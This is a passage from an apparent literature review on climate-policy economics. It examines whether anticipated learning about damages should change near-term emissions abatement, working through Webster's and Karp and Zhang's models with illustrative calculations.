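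The published successor to this work, *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003), reached the opposite ranking. It uses a two-period model in which the government invests today and may learn about damages before the second period. Today's investment falls if capital is sunk and rises if the stock of greenhouse gas does not decay. It also rises if the risk of damage depends on that stock, regardless of how sunk the capital is or how long the gas lasts. Sunk capital has the largest effect of the three.

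Today's investment depends considerably more on capital convertibility than on the decay of the stock. In the working-paper version, Fisher and Narain (2002) plot investment as each property varies over its whole range. The values for capital convertibility spread over a scale from zero to $35 billion, while those for decay all lie between $18.6 billion and $20 billion. A plausible reason is that one period of investment changes the concentration of carbon dioxide only slightly, so even a large change in the decay rate has little effect on the damage that the investment avoids.

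The 2003 model is better evidence on the ranking than the 1998 simulation, because it varies both properties from one extreme to the other. It supports Kolstad's finding that sunk capital matters more than accumulated emissions. It also shows that accumulated emissions don't always matter more when people can influence the risk of catastrophe, since the model includes that influence and sunk capital still has the larger effect.

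However, neither comparison measures the effect of anticipated learning, because both vary the irreversibilities and hold the prospect of learning fixed. A government might invest $20 billion less because its capital is sunk, but still make that same reduced investment whether or not it expects to learn more.

| Model | What is uncertain | Which side is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* | Severity of damages, learned gradually | Sunk capital, but the effect is small |
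| Pindyck | Future damage per ton | Sunk cost |
| Saphores and Carr | Size of the stock | Neither when shocks are small; immediate cuts when they are large |
| Narain and Fisher, 1998 | Whether a catastrophe occurs and how bad it is | Emissions |
| Fisher and Narain, 2003 | Size of future damages | Sunk capital |

Much of the disagreement in the table arises because the modellers varied different things. That disagreement is no reason to expect the two sides to be equal.

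### When the two irreversibilities cancel exactly

A small example, not taken from any of these papers, shows what exact cancellation would require. There are two periods, and abatement costs c in each. Damages are severe with probability p and otherwise mild. Severe damages cost h in any period in which the government does not abate, and mild damages cost nothing.

Emitting today makes a share r of second-period damage unavoidable. If damages are severe, the government loses rh in the second period even if it abates then. Abating today commits the government to a share s of second-period abatement costs, so it pays sc even if it stops abating.

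Suppose no news will arrive. Abating in both periods costs 2c, and emitting in both costs 2ph on average. Switching from one to the other costs c + ph plus whatever is sunk or locked in, which is never better than the cheaper of the two steady policies. The government therefore abates today if

c < ph.

Now suppose the government will learn the truth before the second period. It will abate after bad news and stop, or not start, after good news. Its total costs are:

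| | Damages prove mild | Damages prove severe |
|---|---|---|
| Abate today | c + sc | c + c |
| Emit today | 0 | h + rh + c |

The bottom right entry assumes that abating after bad news is still worthwhile for a government that emitted at first. This requires c + rh < h, or c < (1 − r)h.

Weighting the columns by their probabilities, abating today costs c + (1 − p)sc + pc on average, and emitting today costs ph + prh + pc. The term pc appears in both, because the government will abate after bad news either way. It should therefore abate today if

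c(1 + (1 − p)s) < ph(1 + r).

Compared with the condition without learning, sunk costs have multiplied the cost of abating by 1 + (1 − p)s, and locked-in damage has multiplied the cost of emitting by 1 + r. The two conditions are identical only if

r = (1 − p)s.

The share s is multiplied by 1 − p because sunk equipment is wasted only if damages turn out to be mild. The term ph already includes the probability of severe damage, so r is not multiplied by p.

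Take p = 0.2, s = 0.5 and h = 100. Without learning, the government abates today if abatement costs less than 20 per period. Since (1 − p)s is 0.4, the effect of learning depends on whether r is below, at or above 0.4.

| Share of later damage locked in, r | Highest cost at which the government abates today, with learning | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.7 | Favours waiting |
| 0.4 | 20.0 | None |
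| 0.7 | 24.3 | Favours abating now |

If r is 0.1 and abatement costs 18, a government that expects no news should abate today, while one that expects to learn should wait. But if r is 0.7 and abatement costs 22, a government that expects no news should emit today, while one that expects to learn should abate. Outside the gap between the two thresholds, learning doesn't change the decision.

The research still has value when the irreversibilities cancel exactly. With r = 0.4 and c = 20, it lowers the expected cost from 40 to 32, whichever choice the government makes today.

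The structure of the problem makes the two irreversibilities oppose each other, since any locked-in damage raises the threshold for abating today and any sunk cost lowers it. Whether they cancel exactly depends on the values of r, s and p, and no economic mechanism brings r close to (1 − p)s.

A change in the probability of severe damage, p, is also enough to end the cancellation. With r = 0.4 and s = 0.5 as before, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers (1 − p)s to 0.25, and learning favours abating now. If p is instead 0.05, (1 − p)s is 0.475 and learning favours waiting. Two irreversibilities that cancelled before a round of research would therefore usually stop cancelling once the results changed the government's beliefs.

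How much the research reveals also matters. Suppose p is again 0.2, but the news will move it only to 0.05 or 0.35, with even odds. With r = 0.4 and s = 0.5, the irreversibilities would cancel under complete learning, but under this partial learning the highest cost at which the government should abate today rises from 20 to about 21.4. If the news will move p only to 0.15 or 0.25, the government will stick with its first choice whatever it hears, and the threshold stays at 20.

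The choice of policy can also shift the balance, as Kolstad's argument for a temporary tax implies. With r = 0.1, learning lowers the threshold from 20 to 15.7. If the government used measures that sink only a tenth of later costs instead of half, the threshold would be 20.4, and the prospect of learning would no longer be a reason to wait.

The example also assumes that a government that emits in both periods suffers damage h in the second, and that its earlier emissions lock in a share r of h, which later abatement can't prevent. If the locked-in damage were instead added on top of h, and no capital were sunk, the government should abate today whenever c < ph(1 + r), with or without learning. Locked-in damage would then strengthen the case for abatement without contributing to the learning effect, just as slower decay does in Pindyck's model.

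Cancellation could explain the small learning effects in so many climate models only if each model fell near the line r = (1 − p)s, even though the models make different assumptions about damages, capital and research.

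## Webster on links between today's and tomorrow's choices

The two irreversibilities in the example above cancel only by coincidence, but Webster's explanation for the small learning effects doesn't rely on coincidence. The prospect of learning can change what a government does today only if today's choice alters the marginal costs of its later one. Webster argued that climate models include very little of this interaction between periods, so they will show almost no learning effect however much there is to learn.

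### When learning cannot matter

In the two-period model, the marginal cost of later emissions x₂ is what one more unit of them adds to the second-period cost C₂(x₁, x₂, θ). Webster's proposition is that if today's emissions x₁ never affect this marginal cost, whatever the severity θ turns out to be, then learning cannot change x₁. In symbols:

if ∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0, then x₁ᴸ = x₁ᴺ.

Webster left the proof to his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty and Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2000), but a short one is enough. If the cross-derivative is always zero, the second-period cost splits into a part that depends on x₁ and a part that depends on x₂:

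C₂(x₁, x₂, θ) = A(x₁, θ) + B(x₂, θ).

A government that expects no news chooses x₁ to minimise

E[C₁(x₁, θ) + A(x₁, θ)] + min over x₂ of E[B(x₂, θ)],

and one that expects to learn θ chooses x₁ to minimise

E[C₁(x₁, θ) + A(x₁, θ)] + E[min over x₂ of B(x₂, θ)].

The last term in each expression is a fixed number that x₁ can't change, so the same x₁ minimises both.

The difference between those two numbers is the value of information. De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, describes the general case, building on work by Jones and Ostroy. A decision maker who expects better information has the same objective as one who doesn't, plus the value of that information, which may depend on the first choice, x₁. If the information is worth less when x₁ is higher, the prospect of learning lowers x₁. Under Webster's condition, the information is worth the same whatever x₁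 is, so expecting it doesn't change today's choice, however valuable it is.

The proposition holds with or without an emissions floor, because the floor limits x₂ equally, whatever the government emitted before. It also holds for a pollutant that never decays, provided each ton does the same harm however much is already in the air. Webster used this point to dispute the explanation he attributed to Kolstad and to Ulph and Ulph, that climate damage in their models was not "irreversible enough" for learning to matter.

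The proposition does not apply to the wild valley because a planner who develops it cannot preserve it later. This is an extreme link between today's choice and tomorrow's, equivalent to an infinite cost of restoring the land.

The proposition also requires that the news arrive regardless of what the government does. Parson and Karwat (2011), in *Sequential Climate Change Policy*, point out that most studies assume this, although governments may also learn from research they fund or from their own policies. If a government can discover the cost of abatement only by abating, its choice today affects what it will know later, and the proposition does not apply.

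### A link is necessary but not sufficient

A quadratic example shows what else learning needs in order to matter. The first-period cost is a·x₁, and the second-period cost is

C₂ = c·x₂² + g·x₂ + d·x₁·x₂ + e·x₁² + f·x₁.

The coefficient d links the periods. If d is positive, higher emissions today make later emissions more costly, for example when damage rises steeply with the stock. If d is negative, higher emissions today make later emissions more attractive, for example when a country builds coal plants that would be expensive to replace. The terms with e and f are costs of today's emissions that no later choice can change. Any of the coefficients may depend on θ.

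Once the government knows the coefficients, its best later choice is x₂ = −(g + d·x₁)/(2c). Substituting this into the total cost and minimising over x₁ gives

x₁ᴸ = (E[dg/c] − 2E[a + f]) / (4E[e] − E[d²/c]).

Without learning, the government has to plan with the average coefficients:

x₁ᴺ = (E[d]E[g]/E[c] − 2E[a + f]) / (4E[e] − E[d]²/E[c]).

If d is always zero, both formulas reduce to −E[a + f]/(2E[e]), as the proposition requires. But they are also identical when d is not zero, provided only g is uncertain. News about g then changes x₂ by the same amount whatever x₁ was, so the information is always worth the variance of g divided by 4c.

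In the table below, a + f = −3 and e = 1. The other coefficients have means of c = 1, d = 1 and g = −3, and each uncertain coefficient has two equally likely values. Without learning, the best first-period emissions are 1.00 in every row.

| What is uncertain | Best x₁ with learning |
|---|---|
| g is −4 or −2 | 1.00 |
| d is 0.5 or 1.5 | 1.09 |
| c is 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.75 |
| d and g are both low (0.5 and −4) or both high (1.5 and −2) | 1.27 |
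| d is low when g is high (0.5 and −2), or the reverse (1.5 and −4) | 0.91 |

In the first row, the government will choose an x₂ of 0.5 or 1.5 depending on what it learns, so learning changes its later policy a lot but doesn't affect what it does today.

According to the abstract of Webster's thesis, learning biases the first choice when the interaction is present and uncertain. The second row fits that description. But the condition is slightly too narrow, because in the third row d is known and learning still lowers today's emissions by a quarter. Uncertainty about c is enough, because c determines how strongly the government will adjust x₂ to its earlier emissions.

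Learning can change today's best choice even when its link to tomorrow's choice is zero on average. If d is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0.5 and the other coefficients are known, the best x₁ is 1.5 without learning and 1.6 with it.

### A missing term in Webster's example

Webster's own example with a link has a simpler second-period cost, c·x₂² + d·x₁·x₂. He dropped the terms in x₁ alone because, he said, they had no effect on the first-period decision. When there is no link, these terms do determine that decision, which equals −E[a + f]/(2E[e]), but they don't change the difference between deciding with and without learning.

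Dropping e·x₁² causes a problem. After the government's best later response, the total cost is

a·x₁ − d²x₁²/(4c),

which curves downwards. Webster's formula for the best choice without learning, x₁ = 2ac/d², therefore gives the highest point of the curve. If a, c and d all equal 1, for instance, the formula gives x₁ = 2 at a total cost of 1, but choosing either 0 or 4 would cost nothing.

Webster's formula with learning has the same problem, which changes the direction of the result. He concluded that learning always lowers x₁ in this example. But when e is large enough for the formulas to give a true minimum and g is zero, learning moves x₁ further from zero, so a government that would emit a positive amount today emits more if it expects to learn. The error does not affect his proposition, which doesn't depend on the example, or his broader point that learning can raise or lower today's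 emissions once today's and tomorrow's choices are linked.

### Two kinds of regret

Webster explained the direction of the learning effect in terms of what the government will later regret. If damages turn out mild, it will emit more in the second period and regret having spent so much on abatement in the first. If they turn out severe, it will cut emissions further and regret not having started sooner. The direction depends on which regret is larger after weighting each by its probability. If the weighted regrets are equal, learning has no effect even though the periods are linked.

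Webster therefore argued that the prospect of learning could raise or lower abatement today, depending on how beliefs are skewed. A government that expects low damages but sees a small chance of very high ones has already planned for the mild outcome. Its main regret would be having done too little, so the prospect of learning should make it abate more now. It should abate less if it expects high damages but sees a small chance of low ones.

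The skew of beliefs doesn't by itself determine whether learning raises or lowers abatement today, though. In the earlier illustration of Ulph and Ulph's result, damage is θ(x₁ + x₂)²/2. Let emissions without policy be 1 in each period, and let θ be 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Learning then lowers the best abatement today from 0.167 to 0.095, even though these beliefs are strongly skewed towards severe damage, which on Webster's account should make learning raise it. The government's ability to cut later emissions after bad news matters more here than the skew. Similarly, in the previous section's all-or-nothing example, a smaller chance of severe damage makes learning more likely to favour waiting.

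Regret therefore usefully describes the reasons for abating more or less now, but the size of each regret also depends on how much the government can correct later. Webster acknowledged that the shape of the marginal costs matters as well as the skew.

### The experiment with the MIT model

Webster measured the effect with the Integrated Global System Model, which MIT researchers had built by joining a model of the world economy to a simplified model of the atmosphere and ocean. The economic part has twelve trading regions, each with ten production sectors. Webster added a widely used damage function by Nordhaus, which calculates the share of world output lost from the rise in temperature. The full model was too slow for the thousands of runs he needed, so he fitted simpler equations that reproduced its results with an error of about 1%.

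The decision maker represents the industrialised countries and minimises the total cost of abatement and climate damage, discounted at 3% a year. Developing countries' emissions grow without restriction throughout the century. The first decision caps annual emissions growth for 2010–2019 at a rate between 0% and 1.4%, where 1.4% means no controls. Choosing 0% also means meeting the full target of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on industrialised countries' emissions, in 2010. The second decision covers 2020–2100 and ranges from a decline of 0.8% a year to growth of 1.2%, where 1.2% means no controls.

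Three quantities are uncertain, and each has a milder value with probability 0.8 and a more harmful one with probability 0.2:

| Uncertain quantity | Milder value | More harmful value |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity (eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) | 2.5°C | 4.5°C |
| Rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat and carbon | 2.5 cm²/s | 0.5 cm²/s |
| Damage from a given amount of warming | Baseline | Eight times the baseline |

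In the learning case, the government finds out before 2020 which of the eight combinations is true. In the other case, it never does.

The best first-period policy was to have no controls, with or without learning, but learning usually changed the second-period policy. The government would learn with probability 0.80 that damages were milder than it had expected, and would then allow more emissions than it would have without learning. It would allow fewer with probability 0.14 and keep the same policy with probability 0.06.

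Webster then looked for beliefs under which learning would matter. Varying the probability of high damage from 0 to 1 made no difference, because the best first-period policy was always to impose no controls. Expecting to learn changed that policy only after he raised the probabilities of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean uptake from 0.2 to 0.85, and then only when the probability of high damage was between 0.95 and 0.975. In that range, a government that expected to learn should restrict emissions more than one that did not. Webster considered such beliefs inconsistent with expert judgement.

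Webster also lengthened the first period from ten years to forty, treated very slow ocean uptake as certain, and tried discount rates from 0% to 10%. The best first-period policy was still almost always the same with or without learning.

### How strong the links were

The MIT model contains some links between periods. If the government does not restrict emissions in the first period, companies build carbon-intensive equipment, some of which can't be moved to other uses later, and this makes later cuts more expensive. Higher emissions also warm the surface of the ocean, which then absorbs less carbon, so later emissions do more damage. Webster judged both effects to be small, along with a third from the depletion of fossil fuels.

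Webster also gave a reason why damages link today's and tomorrow's choices so weakly. Nordhaus's damage function is curved in temperature, but it is nearly linear in carbon dioxide concentration over the range that near-term policy could produce. An extra ton emitted today therefore does almost the same harm however much the government emits later. This is close to the limiting case in Ulph and Ulph's illustration, where the learning effect is zero.

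To measure the links, Webster fitted quadratic costs to the model's output, once for high damages and once for low, and assigned each case a probability of one half to maximize the uncertainty. In the simplified formulas, the first-period choice is a common factor multiplied by 1/E[d²/c] with learning and by E[c]/E[d]² without it. These terms were 0.00738 and 0.00739, a difference of about 0.1%. Webster concluded that the links were very weak compared with the separate effects of each period's policy.

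The calculation supports a small learning effect, but it doesn't measure the strength of the link. If d were ten times larger in both cases, both terms would be a hundred times smaller and their ratio would stay the same. The ratio is close to 1 because the fitted coefficients hardly depend on whether damages are high or low. With high damages, c is 226 and d is 177, and with low damages, they are 196 and 161. One more unit of x₁ therefore lowers the best x₂ by 0.39 units if damages are high and 0.41 if they are low. This response is substantial, but the government can predict it almost exactly without any research.

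The two terms also have the same problem as Webster's simplified example, because the formulas behind them omit e and g. They give only a rough indication that news about damages barely changes how the two periods are connected.

This qualifies Webster's explanation. A modeller could add a strong link between periods and still find no learning effect if the link were the same in every state of the world. The learning effect depends on whether research will reveal something about the link itself, or about how sharply costs rise when the government adjusts.

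### When early policy makes later abatement cheaper

Webster tested his explanation by adding a link that the MIT model lacked. In that model, technology improves at the same rate whatever the government does. But a carbon price might lead companies to develop better low-carbon technology (induced technical change), which would make later cuts cheaper.

Webster represented this link crudely, by letting first-period policy affect the probability that abatement would be expensive in the second period. The strength of this effect could range from 0, as in the original model, to 1, where first-period policy completely determines that probability. With a strength of 0.9 and the original beliefs about climate sensitivity and ocean uptake, anticipated learning changed the best first-period policy over wide ranges of beliefs about damage.

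When the probability of high damage was low, expecting to learn did not change how much a government should restrict emissions. At moderate probabilities, a government that expected to learn should restrict emissions more than one that did not, and at high probabilities it should restrict them less. Webster's account of skewed beliefs predicts this pattern.

The result shows that learning can matter in such a model, but it is weak evidence of how much learning matters in reality. A strength of 0.9 is close to the maximum, and economists had long disagreed about whether early policy has any such effect on technology. Webster reported that a noticeable difference remained when the influence was weaker, but did not say how large the difference was.

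Induced technical change also makes early abatement more valuable whether or not the government expects to learn, and this effect is easy to confuse with the effect of expecting to learn. Webster, Santen and Parpas (2011), in *An approximate dynamic programming framework for modeling global climate policy*, added a similar link to a version of DICE with uncertain abatement costs and seven decisions, fifty years apart. Greater uncertainty about costs slightly lowered the best initial cut in emissions. When each period's abatement reduced the average cost of the next period's, the best cuts rose in every period. They had no comparison case in which the government never learns, so this increase does not measure an effect of learning.

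### What a coarse menu can hide

The finding of no effect has its own weakness, because the government's best choice was to impose no controls, the loosest policy available. Suppose the ideal cap on emissions growth were 1.7% a year without learning and 1.5% with it. Emissions would grow by only 1.4% a year without any policy, so the government would impose no controls in either case, and its choice would not show the effect of learning.

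The gaps between policy options can hide an effect too. Webster's first-period targets were 0.2 percentage points apart, so if the ideal cap moved from 1.17% to 1.13%, the nearest target would still be 1.2%. The gaps can also exaggerate an effect, since a move from 1.11% to 1.09% would shift the nearest target from 1.2% to 1.0%.

Varying the government's beliefs gets around part of this problem, because even a small learning effect will change the point at which the government switches policies. In the narrow region that Webster found, expecting to learn lowered the probability of high damage needed for a tighter policy from about 0.975 to 0.95. That shift is small, and the size of the steps between policies can't explain why. But with the original beliefs about climate sensitivity and ocean uptake, no probability of high damage justified any controls, so the government always chose no controls,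 the lowest option on the menu. Those runs don't show how large the learning effect would have been if the choice had not been stuck at that limit.

This also complicates the experiment with induced technical change, which makes early abatement more valuable. That moves the government away from the edge and could reveal a learning effect that was already there. The narrow region is a better comparison because the government had left the edge there without induced technical change, and the learning effect was still small. This suggests that the added link caused much of the learning effect in the experiment with induced technical change, although the two experiments also assumed different beliefs about the climate.

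Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, ran a similar comparison with global policies for 2010–2030 and 2030–2100. Under his standard assumptions, the best first-period policy was again no abatement, whether or not the uncertainty would be resolved in 2030. The mildest alternative was a tax of $5 per ton of carbon, so this comparison, too, could not show whether learning changed the best tax by a dollar or two. When he varied the probability of high damage, learning made the best policy stricter at some values and looser at others.

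In that paper, Webster used two opposing irreversibilities, in the capital stock and in the climate, to explain why the direction of learning's effect on near-term abatement varies with beliefs. This resembles the popular explanation for why learning effects are small, but he did not say that the two irreversibilities cancel. He also estimated that knowing the truth before the first decision would be worth $79 billion, and noted that this figure does not show whether to delay abatement.

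The 2008 paper is mainly about another link, the difficulty of changing a policy once it is in place. One version adds a cost that grows with the square of the difference between the later policy and the earlier one. Even a small cost of this kind raised the best initial tax from zero to $5, because a government that may need deep cuts later has reason to start early. Both figures are for a government that will learn the truth in 2030, so the increase comes from the difficulty of changing policy, not from learning. In the quadratic example, such a cost would change d by a known amount. If only g were uncertain, the prospect of learning would still make no difference, however hard the policy was to change.

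### Webster's verdict on the models

Webster thought it premature to conclude from the MIT experiment that governments can ignore the prospect of learning, because existing models left out the most important links between today's and tomorrow's choices. He called the models "inadequate for addressing this question." Besides induced technical change, he wanted modellers to include damage that jumps at a threshold, such as the collapse of an ecosystem, and changes in the ocean currents that warm Europe. Modellers had omitted these because scientists understood them poorly, but Webster argued that this uncertainty was what could make learning matter.

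Parson and Karwat made a similar request in their review. They count Webster's 2002 version in *The Energy Journal* among the studies showing that learning can raise or lower optimal near-term abatement. They also add political links to the list. For example, a government that issues long-lived emission permits creates a group of owners who will lose money if a later government weakens the limits, and who will therefore resist the change. Today's policy then affects how easily a future government can respond to good news.

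Webster's evidence supports his criticism of the models better than it supports any estimate of the true learning effect. His proposition identifies a case in which the effect must be zero, and the MIT model is close enough to that case that a small effect is unsurprising. Measurements are needed to determine whether the missing links are strong and uncertain enough to make the effect large. His experiment with induced technical change assumed the strength of one of these links instead of measuring it.

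He also doubted that learning explained why people disagree over climate policy. He argued that those who want to wait and those who want to act mostly agree that knowledge will improve, but disagree about how much damage warming will do and how much abatement will cost.

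## Karp and Zhang on learning that never stops

Webster's criticism suggests building a model in which today's emissions clearly affect the cost of tomorrow's, and in which research will reveal how strongly. Karp and Zhang (2006) studied such a model in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages*. The government doesn't know how steeply climate damage rises as carbon accumulates, and it receives news about this every decade, forever. Karp and Zhang proved that expecting this news always lowers abatement today, and they put the reduction at 16–20%. Within ordinary cost-benefit analysis, this is probably the strongest published case against the view that learning barely matters. The proof supports the direction of the effect, but the reported percentages are larger than the model's formulas can produce.

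### A stock whose harm is uncertain

Each period lasts ten years. The cost of abatement grows with the square of the amount abated, so every further ton costs more to avoid. If S is the stock of carbon in the air, x is what people add in a decade and Δ is the share that remains ten years later, the next stock is ΔS + x. The damage in each decade is

D = ½ G (S − S̄)² ω.

Here S̄ is the pre-industrial stock, at which there is no damage, and ω is a random shock that averages 1. The unknown is G, which measures how much the harm from one more ton rises as the stock grows.

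At the end of each decade, the government observes the damage and calculates

2D/(S − S̄)² = Gω.

One observation does not reveal G, because the shock may have been unusually large or small, but many observations together nearly do. The result does not depend on S, so the government can't learn faster by polluting more. Economists call this passive learning. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, Gerlagh and Liski (2018) instead study a society that learns from whether severe impacts occur at all.

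Two-period models have to assume how much harm the final stock of greenhouse gases does. In models with many periods, the harm from a ton emitted today depends on all later decisions and on the new information that will inform them.

### Why more news means less abatement

If the government expects only one piece of news, the argument is the same as in the two-period quadratic example. A government that comes to expect a higher G will cut later emissions more, so the harm from a ton emitted today rises less than in proportion to the expected G. In the calibrated model without learning, raising the damage estimate by 170% raises optimal abatement by only 138%. The prospect of news therefore lowers the expected harm from a ton emitted today, and the government emits more.

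Karp and Zhang then extend the argument from one piece of news to any number. More learning can't make the government worse off, whatever the stock. In their model, total future cost is a quadratic function of the stock, so the squared term outweighs the others at very high stocks. Learning can be beneficial there only if it shrinks that term and so reduces the harm from an extra ton. They also prove that, under conditions their climate calibration meets, learning reduces this harm at every stock above zero. Each additional decade of expected news therefore lowers today's abatement further.

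Karp and Zhang compare the effect of anticipated learning to that of a more optimistic belief about damages. The government can limit the harm from bad news by cutting emissions and gain more from good news by relaxing its policy. The effect has the same direction in most of Ulph and Ulph's simulations.

If the government has underestimated the damage, however, learning will eventually lead it to abate more than it would have otherwise.

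### The reported reductions

Karp and Zhang calibrated the model to a stock of 781 billion tons of carbon, compared with 590 billion before industrialisation, and a discount rate of 3% a year. Their low, moderate and high estimates of the damage from doubling the pre-industrial stock are 0.3%, 1.33% and 3.6% of world output. The high estimate is the average from Nordhaus's survey of experts, whose answers ranged from 0% to 21%.

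They report that learning lowers first-decade abatement by 16%, 19% and 20% respectively. Their formulas also give the level of abatement without learning, so these percentages can be converted into shares of emissions:

| Estimated loss from doubled carbon | Abatement without learning, share of emissions | Abatement with learning, share of emissions | Reported fall in abatement | Resulting rise in emissions |
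|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of output | 2.4% | 2.0% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 1.33% of output | 9.8% | 8.0% | 19% | 2.1% |
| 3.6% of output | 23.4% | 18.7% | 20% | 6.1% |

The reduction in abatement grows with the initial uncertainty about G and shrinks as the signals get noisier. In the main calibration, the logarithm of the damage shock has a variance of 0.63. The reduction remains significant at variances well above this and becomes negligible only at very high ones (Karp and Zhang give the example of more than 400). Signals would already be nearly uninformative at a variance of 100, where fifty years of observations would reduce the variance of the government's beliefs by only 3%.

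### What a perfect signal could do

At the opposite extreme, a signal reveals G exactly before the next decision. Nothing is then left to learn, so the formulas without learning apply to each possible value of G. Averaging the harm from an extra ton over those values gives the effect of complete learning. By the logic of Karp and Zhang's proof, noisy signals must have a smaller effect, even if they keep arriving forever.

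| Estimated loss from doubled carbon | Reported fall in abatement | Fall in abatement with complete learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of output | 16% | about 1% |
| 1.33% of output | 19% | about 4% |
| 3.6% of output | 20% | about 6% |

The reported reductions are all well above this ceiling. They also barely shrink when damages are low, whereas in the two-period quadratic example the percentage reduction falls towards zero as damages do.

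A second result has the same problem. Karp and Zhang compared a carbon tax, which lets firms choose their emissions at a given price, with a quota, which fixes the amount. For the high damage estimate, they report that learning raises the tax's advantage from $29.6 billion to $30 billion. Their formulas reproduce the first figure, but give only about $29.7 billion with complete learning.

Since the results without learning match the formulas, the discrepancy probably comes from the numerical approximation Karp and Zhang needed for endless learning. The discrepancy does not affect the theorem, but it means the model supports a fall in abatement of at most a few percent, which is much closer to what earlier modellers found.

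### Large or small

Even the reported 19% can look large or small, depending on whether an economist reports abatement or emissions. If the government would abate 9.8% of emissions without learning, a 19% cut in abatement lowers that figure by 1.9 percentage points, which raises emissions by about 2%. Over the first decade, about 2.2 billion more tons of carbon would stay in the air, or 0.3% of the existing stock.

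This may explain an apparent conflict between two papers by Karp and Zhang. In *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2001), they concluded that the optimal level of emissions is "not sensitive" to the possibility of learning about damages. Their 2006 paper reports a significant reduction in abatement. Both statements could describe the same result, although the earlier model also included learning about abatement costs.

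The relative measure is more useful for setting a carbon tax, and the absolute measure for judging what the decision does to the climate. Because the cost of abatement is quadratic, the tax is proportional to abatement, so both fall by the same percentage. With the moderate damage estimate, a 19% reduction would lower the tax from about $22 to $18 per ton of carbon.

Each measure can mislead when optimal abatement is small. If the government would cut emissions by only 2.4% without learning, learning can reduce that cut by at most 2.4 percentage points, so any fall will be small in absolute terms. But a change too small to matter for the climate can still be a large percentage of the original abatement.

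The shape of the cost curve matters too. Karp and Zhang fitted their quadratic curve to a cost function by Nordhaus over cuts of 0–75%. It fits well over the range as a whole but greatly overstates the cost of small cuts. Reducing emissions by 9.8% costs about $126 billion per decade on their curve and $25 billion on Nordhaus's. If the tax fell from $22 to $18 on Nordhaus's curve, abatement would fall from about 19% of emissions to 17%. This drop of about two percentage points is similar to the drop on the quadratic curve, but it is only 11% of abatement instead of 19%.

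### Starting with the wrong belief

Karp and Zhang also examined a government that is far too optimistic, expecting a doubling of carbon to cost 1.33% of output when the true figure is 3.6%. At first it abates 8.0% of emissions, compared with the 23.4% it would abate if it knew the true figure. If the signals are typical, its estimate rises to about 2.2% after one decade and 3.0% after five. Within fifty years, the expected carbon stock is very close to the path a fully informed government would have followed.

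The main reason is that the stock of carbon in the air changes slowly. In the first decade, the mistake adds about 18 billion tons of carbon, just over 2% of what is already there. The government corrects most of its error before many decades pass.

Karp and Zhang also assume that the government learns quickly. They treat its initial knowledge as equivalent to one decade of observations, so the first new signal halves the variance of its beliefs. In their model, the government can measure the damage carbon causes and already knows that this damage grows with the square of the excess stock. A real government would have to separate climate damage from everything else that affects the economy, and would probably learn more slowly.

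Although a temporary mistake costs little, Karp and Zhang conclude that substantial abatement is optimal even while research continues. A later review, *Learning and climate change*, reports a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not justify postponing emissions cuts. Karp and Zhang's model is consistent with this if postponing means making no cuts at all, but it implies that a government that expects to learn should leave a small part of its abatement until later.

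In *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages Are Unknown*, Rudik (2020) uses an integrated assessment model to estimate that learning about damages is worth $750 billion, but a high value of information doesn't imply a large learning effect.

### What the model leaves out

The model lets emissions fall below zero, so the government could respond to bad news by removing carbon from the air. If it often wanted to do that, the theorem would have little bearing on a world in which it can't. Karp and Zhang therefore checked, and calculated that zero emissions would become optimal only if the government expected a doubling of atmospheric carbon to reduce world output by more than 61%. That is almost three times the loss given in the most pessimistic answer to Nordhaus's survey.

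Karp and Zhang then ran 1,000 simulations of 500 years for each of several true damage levels, with the government starting from the moderate estimate. Its belief never reached the threshold, even when the true loss was 42%. The chance of reaching it was noticeable, at 7%, only when the government also started out expecting a 42% loss. They concluded that the floor essentially never binds.

However, their formulas give a lower threshold. At the current stock, zero emissions become optimal at an expected loss of about 35%. After a century without controls, the larger stock would lower this threshold to about 8%. The floor could therefore bind if an overoptimistic government let carbon build up and then learned that damages were severe. This is still unlikely for a government that starts with the moderate estimate and abates as it learns. Including the floor would make the learning effect smaller,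 as in the two-period example.

The model also excludes catastrophes, and Karp and Zhang acknowledged that irreversible ones would weaken their conclusion and might overturn it. They knew of no study of how anticipated learning about such a risk would affect policy. They suspected that this learning would favour abatement, because a government that expects to learn more about the risk has more to gain from avoiding the catastrophe until it does.

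Another limitation concerns research and other investments that pay off only later. In the model, abatement today and tomorrow are substitutes because both reduce the future stock. Research on low-carbon technology may instead make later abatement more effective. If its results are most useful once the government understands the damages, expecting to learn is a reason to spend more on research today. But if the government doesn't yet know which technology will be appropriate, expecting to learn could also be a reason to wait.

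Not every investment of this kind reverses the result. In an earlier paper, Karp and Zhang considered equipment that makes later abatement cheaper by an amount that doesn't depend on what the government learns about damages. They expected the prospect of learning to lower both investment and abatement in that case, because that prospect still reduces the harm from each ton in the air.

The direction of the effect also depends on what is unknown. In Karp and Zhang's model, the government knows how emissions change the stock and is uncertain only about the resulting damage. *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) makes climate sensitivity the unknown in a version of DICE, where anticipated learning slightly raises the optimal carbon tax, from $7.87 to $8.52 per ton of carbon dioxide.

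## Jensen and Traeger on the speed of learning

Climate sensitivity takes a long time to learn because each year's temperature reflects the weather as well as greenhouse gases, and the oceans delay much of the warming for decades. Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, studied how much a government should abate while it is still learning the sensitivity. They found that uncertainty about the sensitivity raises the optimal carbon tax by about 25%, but that the speed of learning has a negligible effect on emissions today.

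### How DICE handles changing beliefs

In the standard version of DICE, the government knows the climate sensitivity, so a computer only has to find the best path for emissions and investment. A government that is still learning needs a rule that covers every temperature and every belief it might end up with. Jensen and Traeger describe its situation with six numbers: the capital stock, the carbon stock, the temperature, the date, and the mean and variance of its belief about sensitivity. The rule comes from the equation

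V(this year) = max over consumption and abatement of {utility this year + β × E[V(next year)]},

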